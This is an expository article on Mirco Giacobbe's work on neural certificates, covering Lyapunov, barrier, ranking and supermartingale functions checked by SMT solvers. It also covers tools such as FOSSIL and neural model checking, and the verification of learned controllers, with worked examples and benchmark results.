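# Mirco Giacobbe on neural certificates and provably safe learned controllers

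## Giacobbe's research and the idea of a neural certificate

Mirco Giacobbe is a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Formal verification has traditionally relied on symbolic reasoning, the manipulation of logical formulas. Giacobbe and his co-authors add machine learning by training a neural network to serve as the central piece of a proof, called a *neural certificate*. They then use an automated reasoning program to check that the proof holds. They have applied the idea to control systems, software, hardware designs and systems that involve chance.

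Giacobbe wrote his doctoral thesis, *Automatic time-unbounded reachability analysis of hybrid systems* (2019), at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria under Thomas A. Henzinger. It concerned systems that couple digital components to physical ones, and guarantees about them that hold for unlimited time. He then went to the University of Oxford, where his staff page lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in two groups, System Verification and Control and Verification. He now works at the University of Birmingham. He gives his title as associate professor on his own site, but the university's profile still lists him as a lecturer. He is also chief executive of Zeroth Research, a new non-profit in Birmingham, according to his profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects.

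### Models, specifications and certificates

Every proof of this kind is about a system model, a mathematical description of how the system's state changes. The state is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum. In continuous time, the model is a differential equation ds/dt = f(s, u), where s is the state and u is an input such as a motor's torque. A controller, or policy, is a rule u = k(s), often a trained neural network, that sets the input based on the current state. Substituting this rule into the equation gives a closed loop, ds/dt = f(s, k(s)), in which each starting state has exactly one future path, called its trajectory.

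A specification states precisely how the system must behave. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, write specifications as statements about trajectories, for example that every trajectory from a given set converges to a given point, or that none of them ever enters a given region.

A tester would run the closed loop from many starting states and watch for violations. Ten thousand clean runs show that no violation occurred from those ten thousand starting states for as long as each run lasted. The starting set usually contains infinitely many states, and the system must remain free of violations forever. A proof covers every state in the set and all future time, but only for the model. If the model leaves out friction, the proof doesn't guarantee that a system with friction is safe.

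Certificates make such proofs manageable. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and meets certain conditions. Each condition concerns a single state and the direction the system moves from there. If the conditions hold at every state in the required region, a short mathematical argument extends them to whole trajectories, so nobody has to solve the differential equation. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the conditions a proof rule and notes that computer scientists have long used the same method to prove that programs terminate, with functions that decrease at every step.

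In his talk abstract *Neural certificates*, Giacobbe (2025) bases the whole approach on the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. Finding one means showing that *there exists* a function such that the conditions hold *for all* states. When checking one, the function is already fixed, so only the "for all" remains. The search can also be unreliable, because a bad candidate fails the check. This makes it possible to use gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, even though it guarantees nothing about the network it produces.

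A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the checking. It decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers or bits true, and returns such values if they exist. To prove that a condition holds everywhere, one gives the solver a formula describing a state that violates it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no violation exists. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. This one is sound regardless of the quality of the training, because the solver cannot return "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists, barring bugs in its code.

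### Training a Lyapunov function

The oldest certificates in control engineering are Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. Suppose the system has an equilibrium, a state at which it stays put, and place it at the origin. A Lyapunov function V on a region D around the origin satisfies

- V(0) = 0,
- V(s) > 0 at every other state s in D,
- dV/dt = ∇V(s) · f(s) < 0 at every other state s in D.

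The gradient ∇V(s) points in the direction V rises fastest, and f(s) is the direction of motion, so a negative product means that V decreases as the system moves. V behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It keeps falling along the trajectory, cannot fall below zero, and can stop falling only at the bottom.

For linear systems, a quadratic V is always enough and algorithms can find it, but no general method exists for nonlinear systems. Engineers have built Lyapunov functions by hand or by numerical optimisation, which rounding errors can make unsound. Earlier sound methods required the user to supply a template, a formula with blanks for the coefficients. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), which Giacobbe wrote with Abate, Ahmed and Andrea Peruffo, replaced the template with a neural network.

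Their main example is a system with two state variables,

dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y,

on a disc of radius 100 around the origin. The network has one hidden layer of two neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of x and y and squares it, and the output adds the two squares:

V(x, y) = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

There are no constant terms, so V(0) = 0 for any weights. A sum of squares is never negative, which almost guarantees the second condition. The main task is to find four weights that make dV/dt negative.

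The method, a learner-verifier loop, begins with a random sample of points from the disc. The learner adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the candidate does. At a sample point s the loss is

LR(dV/dt + ε) + LR(−V + ε),

where LR(p) equals p when p is positive and a·p when it is negative, with a a small positive constant. A point that violates a condition therefore adds a large penalty, while a point that satisfies both earns a small reward that goes on growing as the margin widens. The offset ε, 0.01 in the experiments, asks for a little more than bare satisfaction.

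When the candidate passes on all the samples, it goes to the verifier, the SMT solver Z3. With the weights fixed, Z3 searches the disc, excluding the origin, for a state where dV/dt ≥ 0 and, separately, for one where V ≤ 0. Any such state is a counterexample. It is added to the samples along with 20 random points near it, and the learner trains again. The nearby points are included because a learner that sees only one new point tends to fix that point and fail right beside it, which leads to long runs of nearly identical counterexamples. In the example, Z3 found counterexamples to the first two candidates and none to the third, which completed the proof.

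A calculation by hand, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, makes the failure and the repair visible. Take the obvious candidate V = x² + y². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + xy) + 2y(−y) = −2x² + 2x²y − 2y².

At the point (10, 2) this is −200 + 400 − 8 = 192, so V rises there and the candidate fails. The trouble comes from the term 2x²y, and a heavier weight on y can outweigh it. With V = x² + 2500y², which is the same network with w₁ = 1, w₄ = 50 and the other two weights at zero, the derivative at (10, 2) drops to −19,800. On the disc as a whole,

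dV/dt = −2[x²(1 − y) + 2500y²].

For y ≤ 1 the bracket is positive everywhere except at the origin. For y > 1 it is positive as long as x²(y − 1)/y² is below 2500. On the part of the disc where y > 1, x² is less than 10,000 and (y − 1)/y² is at most 1/4 (at y = 2), so the product stays below 2500. The condition therefore holds on the entire disc. Z3 checks the same kind of condition automatically for weights that don't allow such simple algebra.

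Abate and colleagues write that the system is then asymptotically stable within the region. Edwards and colleagues more carefully state that a Lyapunov function on its own shows only that *some* set of starting states around the equilibrium converges, not how large that set is. To certify a particular starting set, one must fit it inside a level set {V ≤ β} that itself lies within the region. In the hand-made example, the largest such level set is the ellipse x² + 2500y² ≤ 10,000, which extends 100 units from the origin in each direction along the x-axis but only 2 along the y-axis. A trajectory from (50, 50) starts well inside the disc, but its x-coordinate initially grows at a rate of 2,450, so it leaves the disc almost at once. It eventually converges to the origin because this system is stable on the whole plane, but the certificate on the disc doesn't prove that.

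### How far the method reached

Abate and colleagues repeated the synthesis on discs of different sizes with networks of different shapes. They stopped a run after 100 rounds and gave the verification 30 seconds. A selection of the times, in seconds:

| Radius | 2 neurons | 5 neurons | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | Two layers (10, 5) | Two layers (100, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 2.28 | 9.74 |
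| 50 | 0.11 | 2.27 | 7.02 | 110.25 | 3.26 | 158.09 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 1.90 | 11.46 | 119.40 | 222.12 | timeout |
| 200 | 48.17 | 23.10 | 30.89 | 301.71 | timeout | timeout |
| 500 | timeout | 70.65 | 12.01 | 371.65 | timeout | timeout |

Adding a second layer did not help. Of the five two-layer networks in the experiment, only one finished at radius 100, and none finished at 200 or beyond. Squaring twice produces polynomials of degree four, which are unnecessary for this system and harder for the solver to handle.

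The timeout of the two-neuron network at radius 500 has a different explanation. Abate and colleagues suggest that a small network may lack the flexibility for a large region. But the hand calculation carries over to any radius r with the function x² + (r²/4)y², so at radius 500 a two-neuron network with weights 1 and 250 is a valid certificate. The certificate existed and the loop failed to reach it. A timeout, in other words, is evidence about the search, and says nothing either way about the stability of the system. (The coefficient has to grow with the disc in this construction, which fits a known fact about the system: no single polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the entire plane.)

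The comparison with other tools, on four systems restricted to states with no negative coordinates, was favourable but less one-sided than the abstract's "faster and over wider spatial domains" suggests. Neural Lyapunov Control, an earlier learner-verifier method, reached only radius 1 and proved a weaker kind of stability, because it had to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. The new method reached at least radius 100 on all four systems and was faster than Neural Lyapunov Control on three. SOSTOOLS, a toolbox for numerical optimisation, did better on the example system, reaching radius 800 in 6.67 seconds, while the neural network reached radius 500 in 12.01 seconds. But SOSTOOLS does not verify its own output, and on two of the other systems its coefficients were so awkward that Z3 ran out of time checking them.

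These timings also show that checking a candidate can take far longer than finding one. On one system with three variables, the method took 33.27 seconds, of which Z3 accounted for 33.11. Checking is logically simpler, but the solver has to reason exactly about a continuum, while training only has to satisfy a finite sample. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier is sensitive to the number of state variables. They also acknowledge that the loop may go on forever, with each new candidate producing another counterexample, so the method is sound but not guaranteed to give an answer.

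### Barrier functions

Many safety requirements concern places that a system must never reach, and for these the usual certificate is a barrier function. It needs a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, and no equilibrium at all. A function B is a barrier function if

- B(s) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(s) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- dB/dt < 0 at every state where B(s) = 0.

A trajectory starts where B is zero or negative. It would have to cross the surface B = 0 from below to reach an unsafe state, and B could not be falling at the moment of crossing. The third condition requires B to be falling on that surface, so the trajectory never crosses it.

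A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles down and must fall everywhere in its region, whereas a barrier function must fall only on one surface and allows trajectories on the safe side to keep moving forever. Lyapunov functions also yield barriers. In the example above, B = x² + 2500y² − 10,000 proves that no trajectory from inside the ellipse ever leaves the disc. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) observe in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* that this method works only when the initial states lie around a stable equilibrium.

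That paper, which Giacobbe did not co-write, extended the learner-verifier loop to barrier functions. This created a new difficulty in training, because the third condition applies only on the surface B = 0, where random samples almost never land. Peruffo and colleagues instead trained on a belt of states where B is close to zero. The learner then tended to produce candidates whose belts contained no samples and so incurred no penalty. To prevent this, the team replaced the penalty with a reward for samples in the belt at which B was falling, so training favored candidates that kept samples there.

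They state the third condition slightly more weakly, as dB/dt ≤ 0, which can let an unsafe system pass. For example, suppose a single variable moves steadily to the right, dx/dt = 1, and B = x³. This function is negative for initial states between −2 and −1 and positive for unsafe states between 1 and 2, and its rate of change is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. All three conditions hold with the weaker inequality, but every trajectory from the initial states enters the unsafe set. The strict inequality rules out such functions.

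### FOSSIL

Giacobbe contributed to barrier synthesis through FOSSIL, a software tool he presented with Abate, Ahmed, Alec Edwards and Peruffo at a hybrid systems conference in May 2021 (Abate, Ahmed et al., 2021). The program handles both Lyapunov and barrier functions. The user supplies the differential equation, the sets and the shape of the network, and the loop runs without further help. A poster by the same five people, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates* (Edwards, Abate et al.), gives the strict version of the barrier conditions.

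The tool added two components to the loop. A translator turns the trained network into a formula for the solver. A consolidator improves each counterexample before passing it to the learner. It samples nearby points and also climbs the gradient from the counterexample to find where the violation is worst. In the poster's case study, the initial and unsafe sets are non-convex, so no simple curve separates them. FOSSIL found and verified a barrier function with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each in 60 seconds and two rounds.

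Training starts from random weights, so the outcome can vary from run to run. To measure this variation, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, ran the original tool ten times on each of four benchmarks. It succeeded in nine or ten runs on each of the two stability problems, but only once on one barrier problem and five times on the other. Successful runs on the barrier problems took about 100 seconds on average. The new version, on which Giacobbe is not an author, succeeded every time on both barrier problems, taking 7 and 29 seconds on average. Edwards and colleagues credit a better loss function, better communication between the components and leaner code.

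Fossil 2.0 also raised the number of specifications from two to seven, including combinations such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe region and then staying near the goal. It handles models that move in discrete steps, and it can train a controller together with the certificate, so that the proof applies to the closed loop that controller creates. In one demonstration, it took 50 seconds to produce a controller for a pendulum with friction and two control inputs, along with two functions. These prove that the pendulum reaches a small target box without leaving a safe region on the way, and then remains in a slightly larger box.

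Over ten runs each, the success rate was 90 or 100 per cent on 16 of the 17 benchmarks. On the other, a safety problem with eight state variables, it was 70 per cent, and runs took two minutes on average. Checking took most of the time on some problems. For one with three variables, the average run lasted 42 seconds, of which training took 0.03 seconds.

In *Fossil 2.0*, a later account of the same version, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) report that other researchers now commonly use the tool as a benchmark, and they thank Ahmed and Giacobbe for their work on the original release. They name the SMT solver as the main obstacle to larger problems. Their results still cover systems with at most eight state variables, and the tool accepts only deterministic models.

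## Certificates for programs, hardware and systems with chance

Computer programs run in discrete steps instead of following a differential equation, and a basic requirement is that they halt. The standard certificate for halting is a ranking function, which assigns a number to each program state. The number must drop by at least a fixed amount δ on every pass through a loop and never go below zero. If it starts at v, the loop can run at most v/δ times.

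Consider a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x < y or x < z, where all three are integers. The function −x drops on every pass but has no lower bound. The same is true of y + z − x, because y and z can start anywhere, and in fact no linear formula works. A function that does is

f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

Neither term can be negative. While the loop runs, x is below y or below z, so at least one term is positive and drops by 1 when x rises. This function is also a neural network with two neurons, each of which replaces negative inputs with zero.

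### Training on runs of a program

In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021) trained such networks on execution traces. Their tool runs a Java program on random inputs and records the variables each time execution reaches the top of a loop. For each pair of consecutive records o and o′, the loss for the network f is max(f(o′) − f(o) + δ, 0), which is zero when f drops by at least δ. The network's structure keeps its output from going negative. An SMT solver then checks whether f drops on every possible pass through the loop. If the check fails, the tool doesn't retrain and gives no verdict.

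They tested it on 124 programs that halt, using networks of seven neurons and allowing a minute per program. On average, the tool proved that 78 per cent of them halt, compared with 81 per cent for AProVE and 77 per cent for Ultimate, two other termination provers. On the 110 programs taken from existing competitions, the neural tool succeeded on 77 per cent and AProVE, an established tool, on 89 per cent. The team wrote the other 14 programs to show the strengths of their approach, using nonlinear loop conditions or conditions joined by "or". The neural tool succeeded on 13 of these and AProVE on three. The networks therefore extended the range of programs that can be proved to halt, but did not replace the older tools.

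Some failures occurred because the solver lacked facts about the program. One loop runs while i < 100, and its variables i and j are always equal at the start of each iteration. Training may produce the function 100 − j, which is correct, but the solver rejects it unless someone also supplies the fact that i = j. Such a fact, true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an inductive invariant.

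### Neural model checking

A hardware design is supposed to run forever, so its requirements concern its behavior over time. Engineers write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". GF p means that at every moment, p is true then or later, so p is true infinitely often. Model checking means deciding whether every execution of a design meets such a requirement.

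Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, turned this task into a search for a ranking function. They use a standard construction to translate the negation of the requirement into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads an execution step by step and accepts it if it can visit certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often. This automaton accepts exactly the executions that violate the requirement. The design and the automaton run together on the same clock. Proving the requirement means showing that no joint run visits accepting states infinitely often.

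A ranking function V for this purpose takes the design's registers r and the automaton's state q. It must satisfy two conditions on every joint step from (r, q) to (r′, q′):

- V(r′, q′) ≤ V(r, q),
- V(r′, q′) < V(r, q) if q is accepting.

Each visit to an accepting state lowers a value that never increases and cannot fall forever, so there can be only finitely many visits.

A small example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the conditions. A three-bit counter repeatedly counts from 0 to 7 and wraps around to 0. It must reach 7 infinitely often, written GF(count = 7). A run violates this requirement if the count is never 7 again after some point. The automaton for violations has a waiting state and a watching state, and the watching state is accepting. In the waiting state, the automaton can read any count, and it may move to the watching state at any step. In the watching state, it can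 continue on any count except 7, where it has no move and the joint run ends.

Let the rank be 8 in the waiting state and 7 − count in the watching state. There are three kinds of step to check:

- From waiting to waiting, the rank stays at 8.
- From waiting to watching, it drops from 8 to 7 or less.
- From watching to watching, the count goes from c to c + 1, so the rank drops from 7 − c to 6 − c.

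The wrap from 7 to 0 would raise the rank from 0 to 7, but it cannot happen in the watching state because the run has already ended by then. If the automaton starts watching at count 4, the ranks are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then the run stops. If the counter had an input that pauses it, a solver would find a step in which the count stays at 3 and the rank at 4 while the automaton is watching. No other function would work either, because the counter could then stay paused forever and the requirement would be false.

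In the actual method, a simulator runs the design and automaton together from random states with random inputs. Each automaton state gets its own set of network weights. For every recorded step, the loss is

max(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε·[q is accepting], 0),

where the bracket is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. Training must bring the total to exactly zero, since any remainder means that a recorded step violates a condition. The tool then rounds the network to whole-number arithmetic, which suits solvers that reason about bits. The rounded copy is the certificate, so rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. The solver looks for any single clock cycle that breaks a condition, and a counterexample goes back into the training data.

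### Results on hardware

Giacobbe and colleagues tested each tool on 194 tasks from ten textbook designs, varied in size, with a limit of five hours per task. Their neural tool completed 180. The leading commercial model checker, which they left unnamed, completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57. They report that their tool completed 60 per cent more tasks than ABC, 34 per cent more than nuXmv and 11 per cent more than the commercial tool, but these figures are differences in percentage points, averaged over all time limits up to five hours.

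The neural tool's lead over the commercial tool came from three of the ten designs, where it completed all 95 tasks and the commercial tool completed 59. On the other seven designs combined, the commercial tool completed 97 tasks and the neural tool 85. The neural tool was also slower on easy problems. For one design, it took a few minutes to sample, train and check, while the other tools finished every task in under a second.

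Most of the difference on the seven designs came from ten tasks on a VGA design. The neural tool completed none of them, because gradient descent got stuck before the loss reached zero and left no candidate to check. The commercial tool proved all ten. The method can prove a requirement but can't refute one, because failed training doesn't show that the design is wrong, and a solver's counterexample shows only that one candidate fails at one step.

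Training failures also varied between experiments. When the team reran the 2024 tool for a later paper, it completed nine of the ten VGA tasks but only three of 14 tasks on an LCD design. It had completed all 14 the first time.

### Adding invariants

The 2024 method checks every conceivable step, including steps from states that the design can never reach, which is too strict for many requirements. The example in the follow-up paper is a six-bit counter that starts at 0. Signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on at exactly 60. The requirement is that a stays on until b comes on. It holds from 0 but would fail from 61, where both signals are off, so a proof must include an invariant that rules out such states.

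In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (NeurIPS 2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues obtained both the invariant and the ranking function from one network by adding a threshold κ. Every initial state must have a value of at most κ, and the two ranking conditions apply only to steps from states with values of at most κ. Since the value cannot rise on those steps, every execution stays at or below κ. In the example, the value starts at 61 and drops by 1 with each tick, reaching 1 when the count is 60.

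They also replaced gradient descent with a solver for linear constraints over whole numbers. The solver starts with no data and looks for weights that satisfy the conditions on all the counterexamples found so far. If none exist, the tool adds neurons to the network and tries again. The tool completed 48 per cent of the tasks with linear functions alone and 87 per cent when it could add neurons.

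The new benchmark had 634 tasks. Safety tasks require that something bad never happens, and liveness tasks that something good eventually does. The tools completed the following numbers of tasks within five hours each:

| Kind of task | New method | 2024 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (206) | 190 | not applicable | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness (219) | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
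| Both combined (209) | 172 | not applicable | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The success rates were 92, 88 and 82 per cent. On pure safety, the new method came last, though most of those tasks took every tool less than a second. Its advantage was greatest on the combined tasks. It was at least 100 times faster than the best competitor on 43 per cent of them, and every other tool ran out of time on 18 per cent. This comparison included no commercial tool, so it doesn't show whether the new method keeps the lead that the 2024 version had over one.

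Only two of the new method's failures were timeouts. The others came from crashes, numerical mismatches and cases where the solver found no weights within the permitted range. The method completed 96 per cent of all tasks when Z3 replaced Gurobi, the default training solver, but Gurobi was on average seven times faster on the tasks it solved.

### Why an average is enough

Ranking functions are too strict a requirement for systems that involve chance, such as randomised algorithms or controllers exposed to random disturbances. Suppose x drops by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3 at each step, and the process halts at 0. This process has no ranking function, because x could rise at every step forever. But x drops by 1/3 per step on average. If a value cannot go below zero and drops by at least ε on average at each step until the process halts, the average number of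 steps is at most the starting value divided by ε. Starting from x = 10, this gives a bound of 30 steps. Any process with a finite average running time halts with probability one.

A value that doesn't rise on average is called a supermartingale, and certificates that use one are called supermartingale certificates. The guarantee above holds *almost surely*, meaning that exceptions, such as endless bad luck, have probability zero. Abate distinguishes such guarantees from quantitative ones, which bound the probability.

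Suppose the same process starts at x = 2 and that x = 10 is unsafe. It isn't almost surely safe, since eight rises in a row would bring it to 10. The function x/10 is never negative, doesn't rise on average, and equals 1 at the unsafe state. It starts at 2/10, so the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most 2/10, and the process is safe with probability at least 0.8. The function (2ˣ − 1)/1023 meets the same conditions but starts at 3/1023, so it is a much tighter certificate, which raises the guaranteed probability of safety to about 0.997.

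### Temporal logic with chance

Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy trained neural networks as supermartingale certificates for halting in *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (2021). Their later paper, *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), extended supermartingale certificates to all of LTL. It used a Streett automaton, which has exactly one move for each input, because the automaton from neural model checking can have a choice of moves, which the standard theory of supermartingales doesn't cover. The Streett automaton's acceptance condition consists of pairs of sets (A, B). An execution satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

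The certificate for a pair, a Streett supermartingale, is a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions at every reachable state:

- in A but not in B, V drops on average by at least some ε > 0,
- in B, V may rise on average by at most some constant M,
- everywhere else, V doesn't rise on average.

If an execution visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, V would have to drop infinitely often with only finitely many chances to recover. A convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund shows that this has probability zero.

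In the paper's first example, a process x starts at 0 and a fair coin decides whether it counts through the positive integers or through the negative odd ones. The requirement, which earlier certificates could not prove, is that x be even infinitely often or eventually stay negative. Each half of the requirement holds with probability only 1/2, but one of them always holds. A is the set of non-negative numbers and B the set of even numbers. The certificate is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. It drops at every positive odd number, rises only at even numbers and stays constant on the negative branch.

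Abate and colleagues found their certificates with constraint solvers and fixed templates, without neural networks. The same search can also choose a controller. In another example, x starts at 100 and at each step becomes κx plus random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The value of x must settle between −1 and 1 without first going below −1. Setting κ = 0.5 achieves this, and the certificate is x + 1 until x settles.

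In 2025, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, by Grigory Neustroev, Giacobbe and Anna Lukina, extended this work to continuous time. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), extended it from proving that a property holds with probability one to proving lower bounds on the probability that it holds. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), appeared at the same conference and proves such bounds with a different certificate, based on another type of automaton.

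### Completeness

A requirement can hold even when no certificate of the chosen kind can prove it. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give the example of a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time, on a fair coin while solvent and on a coin biased against the gambler while in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt for good. But the average time to go from solvency into debt is infinite, as it always is for a fair coin without an upper limit on winnings. A certificate that drops by a fixed ε on average would imply that this time is finite, so no such certificate can exist.

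Their solution divides the proof into parts. One part shows that a gambler in debt has at most a fixed probability, less than one, of ever becoming solvent again. Another shows that a solvent gambler falls into debt with probability one, using a weaker rule that allows the average time to be infinite. Since each spell of debt has at least a fixed chance of being permanent, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. In general, the proof also needs an invariant, and the probability of staying inside it is a lower bound on the probability that the requirement holds.

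The theorem states that such a division exists for every LTL requirement that holds almost surely. If the requirement holds with probability p, the method can prove a bound as close to p as desired. This assumes that next-step probabilities depend only on the current state and don't change over time. The division works for any state space, but the complete certificates cover only countable ones, such as the integers. The result shows that certificates exist, but Abate and Ichtchenko leave open how to find them automatically.

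The form of a certificate also affects how often a search succeeds. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the condition that a certificate's value never be negative, and reports that template-based searches then succeed substantially more often.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it, already produces a function of the state that looks much like a certificate. The value function Vᵖ(s) of a policy p is the average total reward the policy collects from state s, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much, for some γ between 0 and 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, a team that includes Giacobbe, proved that with a suitable reward,

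W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − Vᵖ(s)

is a Streett supermartingale.

The reward is 1 at each step spent in B, or in a region from which the policy never again visits A or B, and 0 elsewhere. The discounted total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so W is never negative. As the policy approaches the reward, the reward is discounted less, so Vᵖ rises and W drops. For example, if a policy always reaches a permanently rewarded region in exactly k steps, then W = 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ at the start. With γ = 0.9 and k = 3, W starts at 2.71 and drops to 1.9, 1 and 0.

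The theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies the requirement with probability one from every state in some invariant set that contains the starting states. The average time to reach the reward from states in A but outside B must also have a common upper limit, which the lending casino lacks. The designer must also know which region the policy stays in without visiting A or B again.

A second theorem removes the last assumption. Its reward function assigns a positive reward r_B in B and a penalty in the rest of A, and the discount applies only at those states. The constant becomes r_B/(1 − γ). The theorem instead requires a common upper limit on the average number of penalised steps before reaching B, and an r_B that is large enough relative to the penalty.

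The experiments covered only a finite maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues tested one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that doesn't. The certificates passed for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, including one that meets its requirement with probability 0.83. A separate model checker confirmed the probabilities.

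The team chose the policies in advance and calculated their value functions exactly by solving linear equations, so the experiments involved no learning. In a continuous state space, a neural network would have to approximate the value function. The approximation could violate the conditions even when the exact function satisfies them, so it would still need a formal check. Abate and colleagues leave that step to future work and note that no method yet learns supermartingale certificates for all of LTL from data.

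## Verifying the learned controller itself

In most of the work described so far, the neural network is part of the proof. If training produces a bad network, the solver rejects it and no harm is done. But a learned controller acts on the system, so a bad one can cause an accident. In *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, Edwards (2024) distinguishes between verifying neural networks and using them as a tool for verification, and notes that research has more commonly done the former.

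In several papers, Giacobbe and his co-authors start with a policy that someone has already trained for performance and ask whether it is safe. Most of their answers rely on abstraction, which they have also applied to systems without a controller.

### Replacing the system with a simpler one

An abstraction is a simpler system whose behaviours include every behaviour of the original. If the abstraction never reaches a bad state, the original doesn't either. The reverse doesn't hold, because the abstraction may have bad behaviours that the original lacks.

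Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a neural network N to approximate the function f in a differential equation dx/dt = f(x). An SMT solver then certifies a number ε such that N(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε at every state in the region of interest. The abstraction is the system

dx/dt = N(x) + d,

where the disturbance d can take any value of size up to ε at any moment.

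One of their test cases, a water tank, shows why the disturbance is necessary. The water level x lies between 0 and 2 and changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. The straight line N(x) = 1.32 − 0.7x, a hand-made substitute for a trained network, approximates this rate with an error of at most 0.18. If the level must stay below 1.9, the tank looks safe according to the line alone, because the level stops rising at about 1.89. In the true model, the level reaches 1.9 after about 4.8 units of time and is still rising at a rate of 0.12. With the error added back, the abstraction allows any rate between −0.19 and 0.17 at that level. This range includes the true rate, so the abstraction can no longer be used to falsely prove the tank safe.

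At every moment, the difference f(x) − N(x) is one of the permitted values of d, so every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the abstraction.

This allowance for error also makes the abstraction pessimistic. If the tank starts at a level of at most 0.01, the abstraction proves that the level stays below 1.62 for the first two units of time. The true level reaches only about 1.30 by then. If the limit were 1.5, the tank would be safe for that period, but the proof would fail and need a closer approximation.

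Abate and colleagues find the network with a learner-verifier loop. Its neurons replace negative values with zero, so the network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. This divides the state space into regions with linear dynamics, which an existing program, SpaceEx, can analyse. A network with H neurons could have up to 2ᴴ regions, but the networks in the experiments had between 6 and 32.

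The team compared the method with Flow*, an established tool that approximates a system with high-order polynomials. Both were used to try to prove six models safe for between one and two units of time. The neural method succeeded on all six. Flow* succeeded on two but was much faster on them, taking 1.3 seconds against 215 on one and 62 against 219 on the other. On a third model, Flow*'s error estimates grew out of control. It couldn't handle the remaining three, including the water tank, because their equations contain roots whose slope is infinite at zero. The neural method took 19 to 59 seconds on those three.

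A closer approximation makes the abstraction more precise but can also make it harder to analyse. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, compared three kinds of network. Step functions give a constant rate of change in each region, the original neurons give a linear one, and smooth sigmoid functions give a single nonlinear equation. The table shows the average error bound, added up over the state variables, and the average total time to build the abstraction and compute its reachable states for one second of motion:

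| Model | Constant | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, 1 variable | 0.22, 7 s | 0.09, 70 s | 0.07, 18 s |
| Model with a cube root, 2 variables | 1.97, 33 s | 0.12, 86 s | 0.08, 368 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | 2.57, 232 s | 0.80, 21 s | 0.35, 133 s |
| Water tank, 6 variables | not tried | 1.30, 426 s | not tried |

The constant version was the fastest on the small models but the slowest with four variables. Gradient descent can't train step functions because their slope is zero almost everywhere, and the substitute method performed poorly on the larger model. With six variables, certifying the error bound took about three quarters of the time, and three of the ten runs exceeded the half-hour limit.

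Edwards and colleagues also abstracted a model that was itself a neural network. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse that network directly. Building and analysing a linear abstraction took 18 seconds on average but gave a coarser result.

### Policies that run forever

Reinforcement learning trains a policy in episodes of limited length, but a deployed policy may run for much longer. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced a method for proving that a neural policy stays safe for unlimited time. It applies to models that move in discrete steps and policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

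The method begins with the set X₀ of initial states. It computes a set X₁ that contains every state the system can reach from X₀ in one step, then a set X₂ for the step after that, and so on. After computing each set, it checks whether that set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. If it does, no later step can lead outside that union, so the union is an inductive invariant. If the union also contains no bad state, the policy is safe forever.

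The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the method encloses them in simpler shapes. The user picks a list of directions, called a template, and the tool finds how far the set extends in each one. It does this by solving an optimisation problem that includes the network's equations and a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active.

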